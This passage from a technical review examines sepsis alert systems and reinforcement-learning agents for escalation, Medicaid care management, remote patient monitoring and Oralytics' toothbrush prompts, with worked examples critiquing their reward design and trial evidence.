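The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins has better results. According to BlackDoctor's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients*, Roy Adams and colleagues followed 590,736 patients that TREWS monitored at five hospitals and focused their analysis on 6,877 of them. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't.

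The study was prospective but observational, and patients were not randomly assigned to a fast or slow response. A prompt response may reflect a well-staffed shift or a patient whose sepsis was obvious, and either could lower mortality even if the alert had no effect. The bias could also run the other way if staff hurried to the sickest patients first. Both groups had alerts, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of answering an alert than for the value of having the system. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* goes too far in treating the difference as a reduction caused by the response.

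COMPOSER, another supervised system, is designed to reduce false alarms by identifying cases that it shouldn't assess. It first gives recent measurements more weight than old ones. It then uses conformal prediction to measure how unusual the patient's data are relative to the cases it learned from. If the data are too unusual, COMPOSER makes no prediction. Otherwise, it estimates the risk of sepsis. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, describes this as learning to say "I do not know" when a sensor fails, values are missing or the patient population has changed.

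This caution resembles pessimism in offline reinforcement learning because it comes from a lack of similar examples, not from a penalty. But if COMPOSER withholds an alert for a patient with sepsis, the patient is no better off than after a miss. Under the 2019 scoring, withholding alerts at onset would improve the score only if fewer than about 3% of them were correct. Such a check also might not have helped the programs at hospital C. Reyna and colleagues found that most clinical variables had similar distributions at all three hospital systems, so many of C's patients might have resembled the training examples.

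Emergency departments have also reported good results from deep-learning alerts. prolekare.cz's *Impact of a Deep Learning Model Predicting Sepsis on Quality of Care* describes benefits for treatment and survival after one such model began warning staff. When a hospital compares patients before and after it switches on an alert, other changes in the same months, such as the staff training that hospitals often introduce with the software, can look like effects of the alert. A trial that randomly assigned wards to start earlier or later would separate the alert's effect from those of other changes more convincingly.

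Some designers reduce alarms after the risk model has made its prediction, without changing the model itself. Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*, trained a recurrent network to predict hospital-acquired sepsis, with the stated aim of minimising false alarms. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a 2026 review, notes that SepsisAI includes logic for suppressing alarms. Such a rule is separate from the learning objective, so a hospital can read, debate and change it without retraining the network.

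Another option is to train the classifier to find as many septic patients as possible while keeping the positive predictive value above a limit of, say, 20%. This is easier to explain to a nurse than a penalty of 0.05, but the limit applies to the alerts on average, so some can still be very doubtful. Suppose 40 of a model's first 100 alerts are real. It could add 100 more of which only 3 are real and still satisfy the limit, since 43 out of 200 is 21.5%. The nurses would answer 97 more false alarms to find those three patients. The extra alerts would also raise the 2019 score, provided they came around the time of onset.

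## Escalation and monitoring outside the hospital

Outside the hospital, an agent may have weeks rather than hours to warn of a crisis, which also gives it more room to warn too soon. Three recent agents decide when to escalate a person's care or how closely to watch them, and each has a different safeguard. *Intelligent vulnerability assessment system for college students mental health* (Huang, Ji and Cheng, 2026) relies on a reward that includes a bonus for early escalation. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) combines penalties with a mask that removes unsuitable actions before the agent chooses. *Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring* (Tamizholi, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) starts its agent with deliberately cautious estimates, which the agent corrects as data arrive.

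In none of these studies did an agent's choice affect a real person.

| | Student agent | Medicaid agent | Remote monitoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Whether to raise a student's risk grade | Which of nine kinds of help to offer | Ordinary or intensive monitoring |
| Data | 217 simulated students | Records of 3,175 patients | Simulated patients |
| Test | 108 of the simulated students | Predicted outcomes for 318 patients | 100 to 500 simulated runs per test |
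| Comparison | A simpler agent and repeated grading | Care that staff actually gave | The best policy for the simulator |
| Reward weights varied? | Some | None reported | No, only the starting estimates |

### A bonus for escalating early

Huang and colleagues designed their agent for a university counselling office. Each week it can keep a student's risk grade (Low, Moderate, High or Severe), raise it, lower it, or ask for more data. Raising the grade is an escalation. The reward is

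$$R=w_1R_{\text{acc}}-w_2R_{\text{cost}}+w_3R_{\text{early}}$$

The accuracy term compares the agent's grade $\hat y$ with a reference grade $y^*$:

$$R_{\text{acc}}=-\big[\gamma_{fn}\max(0,\,y^*-\hat y)+\gamma_{fp}\max(0,\,\hat y-y^*)\big]$$

Here $\gamma_{fn}$ and $\gamma_{fp}$ are penalties, not discount factors. The first is larger, so underestimating a student's risk by one grade loses more than overestimating it by one. The cost term charges $c_{\text{query}}$ for a request for data and $c_{\text{esc}}$ for an escalation. The last term is a bonus:

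$$R_{\text{early}}=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if the agent escalates at } t\le t^*-\Delta \text{ and } y^* \text{ indicates emerging risk}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $t^*$ is the week of the student's crisis and $\Delta$ is a margin of four weeks. Huang and colleagues added the bonus because they wanted to reward early escalation directly and not leave it as a side effect of accuracy. The program needs the date of the crisis only to calculate rewards in training. The agent's state doesn't contain it, so this is not the label leakage of the gait agent.

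Huang and colleagues publish the formulas without values for the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. All three $w$ are 1, $\gamma_{fn}=4$, $\gamma_{fp}=1$, $c_{\text{esc}}=1$, $c_{\text{query}}=0.5$ and $\beta=3$. A student will have a crisis in week 30. The agent currently grades the student Moderate, and an escalation raises that grade by one.

| Week | Reference grade | Keep the grade | Ask for data | Escalate |
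|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Moderate | 0 | −0.5 | −1 − 1 + 3 = 1 |
| 28 | High | −4 | −4.5 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

In week 28, the accuracy term alone is enough reason for the agent to escalate. In week 20, it should escalate only because the bonus outweighs the penalties for escalating and for overstating the student's risk. Without the bonus, escalating would lose 2 points and the agent would wait.

To earn the bonus, the agent must escalate by week 26, but there is no earliest week. Escalating in week 3 would earn the same 3 points if the student's risk already counted as "emerging". The inequality rewards any escalation before the margin begins, although Huang and colleagues describe the bonus as rewarding escalation within a margin of the crisis. The only other condition is that risk is emerging, which they don't tie to a grade. If "emerging" means anything above Low, 58% of the weeks in the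 test data would meet that condition.

The agent can also earn the bonus repeatedly. If the student stays at Moderate and the agent escalates every week from week 10 to week 26, overstating the risk by one grade, it earns 17 points, compared with 1 point for escalating only in week 26. The designers could prevent this by awarding the bonus once per crisis and only between, say, twelve and four weeks ahead. The 2019 sepsis score also set an earliest hour for rewarded alerts, although its penalty for premature ones was small.

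The agent has to act while it is uncertain whether a crisis will come. With these numbers, escalating a student at Moderate is worthwhile if the probability of a crisis at least four weeks away is above 2/3. In the simulated test set, 77 of the 108 students (71%) had a crisis, so an agent that relied only on this average could escalate everyone at Moderate. That policy would work badly on a campus where crises are rare.

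### What the bonus changed in simulation

Huang and colleagues could not obtain individual records from the College Experience Study, which followed 217 Dartmouth students through phone sensors and weekly surveys, so they built a simulator from its published statistics. They trained the agent on 109 simulated students and tested it on 108 others, whose records averaged 92 weeks. They used meta-reinforcement learning, which searches for a starting policy that can adapt to a new student after a little experience.

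One baseline was an actor-critic agent without this adaptation. Another reran a grading model at fixed intervals and gave an alert whenever the grade was High or Severe. The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the positive predictive value across all alert thresholds. An alert counts as correct if the student reaches High or Severe within four weeks.

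| Method | Weeks with an escalation | AUPRC | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 74% | 0.514 | 24.3 weeks |
| Accuracy term only | 19% | 0.737 | 24.0 weeks |
| Actor-critic without adaptation | 100% | 0.380 | 24.7 weeks |
| Grading every week | – | 0.949 | 7.1 weeks |
| Grading every eight weeks | – | 0.906 | 3.3 weeks |

When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty and the bonus together, escalations fell from 74% of weeks to 19%. Removing a penalty should, if anything, make escalation more common, so the bonus probably caused most of the extra escalations. A run that removed only the bonus would have settled this. The agent with only the accuracy term also asked for data 68.5 times per student, presumably because requests no longer carried a penalty.

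The lead time barely changed, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the bonus does not produce earlier warnings. They recommend the accuracy-only reward as the default for most universities. But lead time may be a poor test of the bonus, because the alerts come from a separate rule whose formula doesn't include the agent's escalations. That rule adds up the student's weekly risk scores, with extra weight for a recent rise and less weight for older weeks, and triggers an alert when the total passes a threshold.

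A second simulation supports this suspicion. Huang and colleagues made crises begin suddenly instead of building up, then retrained both versions. The agent with the full reward never escalated, yet its mean lead time was 28.3 weeks. The accuracy-only agent escalated in 46% of weeks and had a mean lead time of 28.2 weeks. Since the full-reward agent never escalated, its lead time must have come from the alert rule.

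The second simulation also reversed the other results. The full reward now had the better AUPRC (0.767 against 0.676) and, by Huang and colleagues' own figures, far fewer escalations, although they write that the accuracy-only agent again escalated less. The accuracy-only reward may still be the better default when risk builds gradually, but they have not shown this for sudden crises.

A lead time of 24 weeks is not clearly an achievement either. It varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of about 25 weeks. Many of these alerts are probably premature, since a counsellor who calls half a year before a crisis may well find a student who is fine. Weekly grading gave seven weeks' notice with a much better AUPRC, and looks more useful to a counselling office.

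Huang and colleagues consider weekly grading too expensive at scale. They count 91.8 gradings per student against 63.0 escalations by the agent. But the agent also uses a new risk score every week, and a grading is only a calculation, whereas an escalation takes a counsellor's time. It is fairer to compare the agent's escalations with the grading model's alerts. The simulated students were at Low in 42% of weeks, so an accurate grading model would flag a student in about 53 weeks on average, even if it also flagged everyone at Moderate.

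They did vary the ratio between the two accuracy penalties, retraining the agent each time:

| $\gamma_{fn}/\gamma_{fp}$ | Weeks with an escalation | High-risk weeks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53.6% |
| 4 | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| 8 | 89.8% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 96.9% | 0.8% |

Most of the change happens between ratios of 1 and 4, where the agent goes from almost never escalating to escalating in four weeks out of five. Doubling the ratio from 4 to 8 adds eight escalations per hundred weeks and prevents less than one miss per hundred high-risk weeks. An office would want to see results for more ratios between 1 and 4 before choosing one. Huang and colleagues also varied the discount factor from 0.80 to 0.99, which changed the lead time by only 0.18 weeks. They did not vary the size of the bonus or its four-week margin.

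They acknowledge that the simulator generates students with the same general structure they assumed when designing the agent. The tests can therefore compare versions of the agent, but they are weak evidence of how any version would perform with real students.

### Masks and large penalties

Basu and colleagues all work at Waymark, a company that provides care management for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They used records from Waymark's programmes in Virginia and Washington. To help prevent emergency department visits and hospital stays, their agent recommends one of nine actions, such as housing assistance, mental health support, substance use support or watchful waiting.

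The reward penalises these events and increases when a patient's calculated risk score falls. The agent also receives a bonus for avoiding an event, scaled to the patient's earlier risk, and another for choosing help that matches the patient's main problem. Unsuitable actions carry a penalty, and a mask also prevents the agent from choosing them. The article describes these parts in words but doesn't give the size of the penalties or the rules of the mask.

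A mask changes the set of actions that the agent can choose from. If $A(s)$ contains the actions that the rules allow in state $s$, the agent chooses

$$\arg\max_{a\in A(s)}Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the rules forbid substance use support for a patient, but the agent values it at 6 points and the best alternative at 1. A penalty of 4 lowers the forbidden action's value to 2, so the agent still recommends it. A penalty of 10 lowers the value to −4, so the agent chooses the alternative. With a mask, the agent chooses the alternative no matter how highly it values the forbidden action.

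An agent also has to learn a penalty from examples. If staff rarely took the forbidden action, the agent has few recorded cases from which to learn that it is bad, and a neural network may assign it a high value by generalizing from other actions. A mask requires no learning, so it works from the first decision.

Making the penalty enormous creates another difficulty, which is easy to see in the algorithm that Basu and colleagues used. It is called SARSA, after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, and it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards

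$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the next action that staff actually took. Suppose a patient in the records got transport assistance one week and an unsuitable service the next, for which the designers charge 100 points. With $\gamma=0.9$, that penalty lowers the target for transport assistance by 90 points, although there was nothing wrong with the transport. If the designers rely on the mask and leave out the penalty, this doesn't happen.

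Masks are less suitable than penalties for actions that are usually wrong but occasionally right, because a large expected benefit can outweigh a penalty but not a mask. Masks can also make an agent more likely to do nothing. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025), another study of Waymark data, lets the agent defer when it finds no safe action. If the patient is about to need hospital care, deferral can amount to a missed event.

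Basu and colleagues used the penalty and the mask together. They credit the mask with part of the reported improvement in fairness between demographic groups, but they describe no runs without the mask or with different reward weights. The separate contributions of the reward, the penalty and the mask are therefore unknown.

### Predicted outcomes for Medicaid patients

Basu and colleagues trained the agent on 2,222 patients, tuned it on 635 and tested it on 318. They could not observe what would have happened if staff had followed its recommendations, so they trained a second neural network to predict how a patient's state changes after each action. They used this network to compare the agent's choices with the care that staff had given.

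The predicted share of patients with an acute event was 46% under the agent and 58% under ordinary care. The 95% confidence interval for this 12-point difference is 2.2 to 21.8 points, so the benefit could be small even if the method is sound. If the estimate is correct, the agent would prevent about one event for every eight patients.

The agent's recommendations differed greatly from staff decisions. It recommended substance use support in 26% of cases, while staff had chosen it in fewer than 0.1%. It recommended mental health support in 4%, compared with 34% for staff. The estimated benefit therefore depends partly on the second network's predictions about the results of substance use support, for which it had almost no examples.

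This also weakens a safety argument that Basu and colleagues make for SARSA. They argue that it keeps recommendations close to established practice because it learns from the actions staff took. SARSA estimates how well each action turns out when staff carry on as usual, but the agent then recommends the action with the highest estimate, even if staff almost never chose it. A pessimistic algorithm would have lowered the estimate for such an action.

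As a check, Basu and colleagues combined their outcome predictions with weights for how likely staff were to take each action. This gave an estimated reduction of 11.2 points, and they infer that unrecorded differences between patients are unlikely to have biased the result much. But both estimates adjust only for differences in the records. If staff offered housing assistance mainly to patients whose circumstances were worsening in ways nobody recorded, it would look ineffective in both. Basu and colleagues say that a randomised trial would provide stronger evidence.

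### A mask based on predicted risk

Designers can also base a mask on a risk estimate instead of hand-written rules. Basu, Patel and colleagues did this in *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025), using 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 Waymark patients. Their system, HACO, estimates the probability that an unplanned emergency visit or hospital stay will soon follow a decision. It masks decisions above a risk threshold, and a second model learns from the remaining decisions which action to recommend. A hospital or insurer can adjust the threshold without changing the reward.

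HACO sets its threshold with conformal calibration, which uses held-out data to find a cut-off that a chosen share of cases will stay below. With a setting of 10%, the cut-off was a predicted risk of 3.8%, and about 90% of predicted risks fall below it. The 10% is therefore roughly the share of decisions that HACO masks, not a limit on harm.

Harm followed 1.82% of all decisions and 1.15% of the unmasked ones, which Basu, Patel and colleagues present as a relative reduction of 37%. However, their risk model uses only the patient's state, so all nine actions have the same estimated risk in any given state, and HACO masks either all of them or none. The lower rate therefore shows that HACO can identify patients at lower risk, but not that a different action would have prevented any hospital stays.

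The masked decisions make up 12% of the total. Based on the published rates, harm followed about 6.7% of them, which accounts for about 44% of all harm in the data. HACO's recommendations therefore leave out the patients who most need a decision. COMPOSER, the sepsis system that declines to assess unusual patients, had a similar problem. In a sample of about 20,000 decisions, HACO's estimated value was similar to that of a model that imitated staff. The imitation model chose the same action as staff 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among nine actions.

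*Test-Time Learning and Inference-Time Deliberation for Efficiency-First Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of data but estimates the risk of each action separately, with thresholds drawn from similar patients. It can therefore mask a home visit and still allow a phone call. Stricter settings only remove actions, so their effect is easier to predict than that of a larger penalty. But the estimates come from past records, so home visits may look dangerous if staff made them mainly to the sickest patients.

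### Learning how closely to watch

Tamizholi and colleagues study a service that must learn while looking after patients. Each patient has a health level from 0 to 20, where 0 is a critical state that ends the service. At every step, the service chooses ordinary or intensive monitoring. Health then rises or falls by one level, and is more likely to rise under intensive monitoring because clinicians can respond sooner.

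The agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, which comes to the same thing. In the simulations, a step of ordinary monitoring costs nothing, a step of intensive monitoring costs 25 for the burden on the patient, and reaching the critical state costs 50,000. The probability of improvement is 0.2 under ordinary monitoring and 0.55 under intensive monitoring, and the discount factor is 0.9. If $V(h)$ is the expected future cost at health level $h$, the Bellman equation makes intensive monitoring the better choice when

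$$C_i-C_o<\gamma(\lambda_i-\lambda_o)\big[V(h-1)-V(h+1)\big]$$

The left side is the extra cost of intensive monitoring. On the right, $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_o$ are the two probabilities of improvement, and the bracket is how much worse it is to go down a level than up. With these numbers, intensive monitoring is worthwhile when the bracket exceeds 79, as it does at low health levels, where a further fall brings the patient closer to the critical state. The best policy is to monitor intensively at level 12 and below. Chandak, Thapa and colleagues had already found such thresholds in *Tiered Service Architecture for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2024), using simulations where the service knew all the probabilities and costs.

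A new service doesn't know them. The algorithm of Tamizholi and colleagues learns them in repeated periods, called epochs:

1. Before the first epoch, the designers enter starting estimates that favour intensive monitoring. They exaggerate its benefit and understate its burden. They also choose a strength $n_0$, and the algorithm treats the estimates as if they came from $n_0$ earlier observations.
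2. At the start of each epoch, the algorithm combines these estimates with everything it has observed so far.
3. It calculates the best threshold for the combined estimates.
4. If that threshold is extreme (below 4 or above 17 in the simulations), it may move it to the nearest of those limits.
5. It applies the threshold to all patients for the whole epoch and records their costs and changes in health.

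Most of the reduction in risk comes from the first step. In one set of simulations, the starting estimate for the burden of intensive monitoring was 0.5 instead of the true 25, which helped set the first threshold at 16. If the first epoch is 75 steps of intensive monitoring, then with $n_0=10$ the new estimate is (10 × 0.5 + 75 × 25)/85, or 22.1, and the initial caution is nearly gone. With $n_0=1{,}000$, the estimate is only 2.2, so the service stays cautious for much longer.

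The fourth step adds exploration. If the threshold were 20, every patient would get intensive monitoring, and the service would learn nothing about ordinary monitoring. The algorithm therefore sometimes lowers the threshold to 17, which moves only patients at levels 18 to 20 to ordinary monitoring. The probability of this change is 95% in the first epoch and about 20% in the hundredth. Many learning algorithms explore by occasionally choosing a random action, which here could leave a patient at level 1 with ordinary monitoring. Lowering the threshold instead confines the experiment to patients in good health. Similarly, if the calculated threshold is below 4, the algorithm sometimes raises it to 4.

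### The guarantee and its limits

Tamizholi and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the threshold never falls below the best one in any epoch, provided that

$$n_0\ge\frac{\sigma^2\ln(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon(\Delta+\varepsilon)}$$

$\Delta$ is the amount by which every starting estimate errs on the cautious side, $\varepsilon$ is an error small enough not to change the best threshold, and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the observations. For a 95% guarantee with $\Delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the starting estimates would have to count for at least 913 observations. (The value of $\varepsilon$ is a guess, since a real service could not know it in advance.)

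They did 100 simulated runs at each of five strengths. The first threshold was 16 and the best was 12. The table shows the number of runs in which the threshold was too low in at least one epoch.

| Strength $n_0$ | Below 12 | Below 11 | Below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 38 | 8 |
| 100 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the errors were small, and the threshold never fell below 4 in any run. The strongest starting estimates prevented all the errors but slowed learning, and meanwhile patients at levels 13 to 16 had burdensome intensive monitoring they didn't need. According to a second theorem, the service eventually settles on the best threshold. The caution from the starting estimates therefore fades with data, as intended, and only the caution in the costs remains.

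The simulations don't quite satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a starting estimate for the cost of ordinary monitoring that is higher than the true cost, but in the simulations both were zero. This probably does no harm if the service observes that cost without error. A starting estimate that errs in the wrong direction would be more serious, for instance if the designers thought they were exaggerating the benefit of intensive monitoring but had underestimated it. The theorem would then no longer apply, and a large $n_0$ would make the mistake last longer.

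The guarantee also doesn't limit how many patients become critical. It only ensures that the service monitors patients at least as closely as the best policy for the costs the designers chose. That policy can depend heavily on the costs. Chandak and colleagues showed earlier that, with many health levels, the best policy never uses intensive monitoring if $\gamma(\lambda_i-\lambda_o)\le C_i/C_c$, where $C_c$ is the cost of the critical state. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens when $C_c$ is about 79 or less. The best threshold would then be 0, so no threshold could be too low. Tamizholi and colleagues use the same true costs in all the experiments they describe in detail, so those experiments do not show how the learned policy would change if the critical state had a different cost.

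They also did not compare the algorithm with another method of exploration or test it on patient data, which they name as the next step. Patients in the model deteriorate one level at a time, but real patients may not. In the model, a patient at level 12 has to get worse at least twelve times before becoming critical, and gets intensive monitoring throughout. A patient who fell from level 15 to 0 in one step would still be on ordinary monitoring when it happened.

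## Prompts sent to patients' phones

Unlike the student, Medicaid and remote monitoring agents, agents that send health prompts to phones have acted on real people, partly because one unwanted message about brushing teeth or going for a walk does little harm. These agents can learn online, meaning that they update their policies from the responses of the people they prompt. A false alarm is a message to someone who didn't need it, and the main harm is that this person may take less notice of later messages.

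### Harm that arrives later

Suppose an app reminds a woman to brush her teeth when she already has the toothbrush in her hand. She glances at her phone and carries on. A designer who considers only that morning would set the false-alarm penalty $F$ to zero. The threshold for a single decision, $F/(F+B+M)$, is then also zero, so the agent should prompt everybody every time.

After forty reminders, a patient may stop reading them (psychologists call this habituation) or delete the app. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, gives burden, habituation and disengagement as reasons why HeartSteps, an app that suggests walks, can't experiment freely with its messages. Alarm fatigue among nurses is similar, although nurses can't remove the monitor the way patients can delete an app.

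An agent that planned ahead could learn to avoid this harm, but it would need enough data to tell how each prompt changes a person's response to later ones. HeartSteps and Oralytics, an app for dental patients, each used a shortcut instead.

### Brushing time minus a charge for recent prompts

Oralytics works with an electric toothbrush that records how long and how hard a person brushes. An hour before the person's usual morning and evening brushing times, the agent decides whether to send a prompt. The prompt may be a small gift, a donation to their favourite charity, or feedback on earlier brushing.

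Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the reward at decision time $t$ as

$$R_t=q_t-C_t$$

Brushing quality, $q_t$, is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the designers capped $q_t$ at 180 so that the agent gains nothing from excessive brushing. $C_t$ is zero if the agent stays silent. If it sends a prompt,

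$$C_t=\xi_1\,[\bar q_t>b]\,[\bar a_t>a_1]+\xi_2\,[\bar a_t>a_2]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\bar q_t$ | Average brushing quality over the past week | 0 to 180 seconds |
| $\bar a_t$ | Average share of decision times with a prompt over the past week | 0 to 1 |
| $b$ | Brushing quality above which a person counts as a good brusher | 111 seconds |
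| $a_1$ | Level of prompting that is too high for a good brusher | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | Level of prompting that is too high for anyone | 0.8 |
| $\xi_1,\ \xi_2$ | Points lost when each condition applies | 100 each (provisional) |

Both averages cover the last 14 decision times and give recent ones more weight. The latest counts for about 11% of the total and the oldest for about 4%. The limit for good brushers is lower because the team expected them to lose patience sooner.

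Suppose that one morning the agent expects a prompt to add 15 seconds of brushing. Its best choice depends on the past week:

| Past week | $\bar q_t$ | $\bar a_t$ | Gain | Cost | Net value of a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushed poorly, prompts at the last 7 decision times only | 60 | 0.63 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Brushed well, same prompts | 125 | 0.63 | 15 | 100 | −85 |
| Brushed poorly, prompts at the last 10 decision times only | 60 | 0.81 | 15 | 100 | −85 |
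| Brushed well, same 10 prompts | 125 | 0.81 | 15 | 200 | −185 |

The agent should prompt only the person in the first row. If it doesn't prompt the good brusher in the second row, $\bar a_t$ falls to 0.58 by that evening. After two days without prompts, it is 0.47, and the agent can send another without a penalty. If the seven prompts had come in the first half of the week instead, $\bar a_t$ would have been 0.37 from the start.

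A 100-point penalty almost amounts to a ban on prompts. In the later trial, participants skipped 48% of their brushing sessions and averaged 131 seconds of good brushing in the rest. A prompt that ended skipping would therefore add about 63 seconds per session on average, still less than the 100-point penalty.

The agent can't apply this ban exactly, because it has to learn the penalty from its rewards using a linear model. In that model, the value of a prompt changes in a straight line with features such as $\bar a_t$, so the model can't reproduce a penalty that starts abruptly at 0.5. The agent can only learn that prompts become steadily less valuable as they become more frequent. It may therefore withhold some prompts at 0.45, where there is no penalty, and too few at 0.55.

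### Why the agent does not plan ahead

Oralytics uses a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement-learning agent that considers the current state but chooses only for the immediate reward, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Trella and colleagues did not expect to have enough data for an agent with many more quantities to estimate. Each person would be in the trial for 70 days, or 140 decisions, and brushing varies a lot from one session to the next. They also wanted an algorithm that would run reliably, because they couldn't easily change it once the trial had begun.

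By the Bellman equation, an agent that does plan ahead should send a prompt when the immediate gain in brushing is greater than

$$\eta(s)=\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')\mid \text{silence}]-\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')\mid \text{prompt}]\Big)$$

Here $V^*(s')$ is the value of the next state under the best policy, so $\eta(s)$ is the future brushing lost by sending a prompt. A bandit treats $\eta(s)$ as zero. Trella and colleagues also assume that a prompt never makes the next brushing session worse, so without a cost term their bandit would have almost no incentive to withhold one. They replace $\eta(s)$ with the cost $C_t$, which they describe as a crude proxy. Ng and colleagues identified reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas $C_t$ is meant to change which action the bandit chooses.

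The agent also has to keep experimenting. It uses Thompson sampling, which sends a prompt with roughly the probability that a prompt is the better choice. If the agent estimates the net value of a prompt at −10 points, and the standard deviation of that estimate is 20, it will send one 31% of the time. Trella and colleagues kept this probability between 10% and 90% in their simulations so that researchers could later compare what happened with and without a prompt. As a result, someone who had already had far too many prompts would still have a 10% chance of getting another.

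### Choosing the weights in simulation

The team built simulated users from the brushing records of 13 people in earlier studies. Nobody in those studies had received prompts, so the team had to assume how much each simulated user would respond to a prompt and how habituation works. When a simulated user had received too many prompts, the benefit of later ones shrank to 80%, 50% or 0% of its former size. The simulator checked again a week later and either reduced the benefit further or restored it.

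For each of these three assumptions, Trella and colleagues tried a grid of values for $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, with 72 simulated users and 100 simulated trials per combination. They judged each combination by the brushing of the average user and of users at the 25th percentile. Setting both weights to zero always gave the worst result. The best weights were generally larger when habituation was stronger, but the best $\xi_1$ was zero for users at the 25th percentile, who rarely brushed well enough for that part of the cost to apply. The team chose 100 for both weights but planned to reconsider them as more data came in.

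Some cost was predictably better than none, because the simulated users lost interest under exactly the conditions that trigger the cost, with the same limits of 111 seconds, 0.5 and 0.8. The simulations show that a bandit can benefit from a cost term when its designers have guessed correctly how habituation works. A better test would have kept the same cost term but used simulated users who tired of prompts at 0.3, or who never tired of them.

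### What the agent learned from real participants

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles took part for 70 days each. The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, after a pilot with 10 people. The system saved seven participants' data incorrectly, which left 72 for analysis. The agent updated its policy every Sunday using everyone's combined data.

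The trial had no control group, but the agent sent prompts at random with known probabilities, so researchers can compare brushing after a prompt with brushing after no prompt. The trial's registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, lists this comparison as the primary aim. The 2024 paper defers this comparison to a later analysis, so it does not establish whether the prompts improved brushing.

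Trella and colleagues examined whether the agent had learned when prompts help. They selected 16 states and tracked the agent's estimate of a prompt's value in each. An estimate can rise by chance, so they built a simulator from the trial data, removed the effect of prompts in the state being tested, and reran the trial 500 times. If the real estimate looked like the simulated ones, the agent had probably learned nothing about that state.

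| Time | Recent brushing quality | Recent prompts | Opened the app the day before | What the agent appeared to learn | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | A prompt helps | Probably real |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | A prompt does not help | Probably real |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | A prompt helps | Probably chance |

The first two results fit the idea that an agent should leave people alone when they are brushing well and have had many prompts. But they don't isolate habituation, because the two states differ in all four features. The agent's estimates also mix the effect on brushing with the penalty the designers wrote into the reward, so a low estimate doesn't have to mean that people had tired of the prompts. The simulated trials reran the same algorithm and should include the same penalty, so the penalty alone is a less likely explanation.

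The team also used the simulator to test their decision to learn one policy for everyone. Pooling the data gave an average of 69.7 seconds of brushing quality per session, compared with 69.4 when the agent learned a separate policy for each person. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile, but a gain of 0.3 seconds would hardly matter clinically.

### Where the restraint came from

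The agent did not prompt very often. The average share of recent decision times with a prompt, $\bar a_t$, had an upper quartile of 45%, so it was above 50% less than a quarter of the time. The upper quartile for recent brushing quality was 100 seconds, also below the limit for a good brusher. If the trial used the limits from 2022, the cost term seldom reduced the agent's reward.

This could mean that the cost worked, and that the agent had learned to stay clear of the levels where it applies. The agent may also have found little benefit in prompting. A third possibility lies in the function that turned its estimates into probabilities. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, give this function as

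$$\rho(x)=L_{\min}+\frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{[1+c\,e^{-bx}]^k}$$

where $x$ is a sampled estimate of the prompt's value, $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest permitted probabilities, and the other letters set the shape of the curve. (This $b$ is not the brushing limit.) Suppose the permitted range is 20% to 80% and $k=1$. For an estimate of exactly zero, the agent will send a prompt half of the time if $c=1$, but only 30% of the time if $c=5$. Such a setting holds back prompts whatever the reward.

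A rerun with $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ set to zero would distinguish between the explanations, at least in simulation. The team had a suitable simulator, but the 2024 paper uses it only to compare pooling methods and check what the agent had learned.

### Faults in the running system

The agent's software failed completely twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 participants in November and 24 in January. Its database couldn't be read on three other occasions. On eight days, the agent lacked one participant's record of app use. The team traced one such fault to a limit on data requests, which the system exceeded as more people joined.

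The designers had prepared for such failures. Every morning the system scheduled prompts for a participant's remaining days, and the phone could follow the last saved schedule if the agent was unavailable. If the system couldn't make a schedule, it chose each prompt with a probability of 50%. These rules kept prompts coming, but they didn't always limit them as the agent would have.

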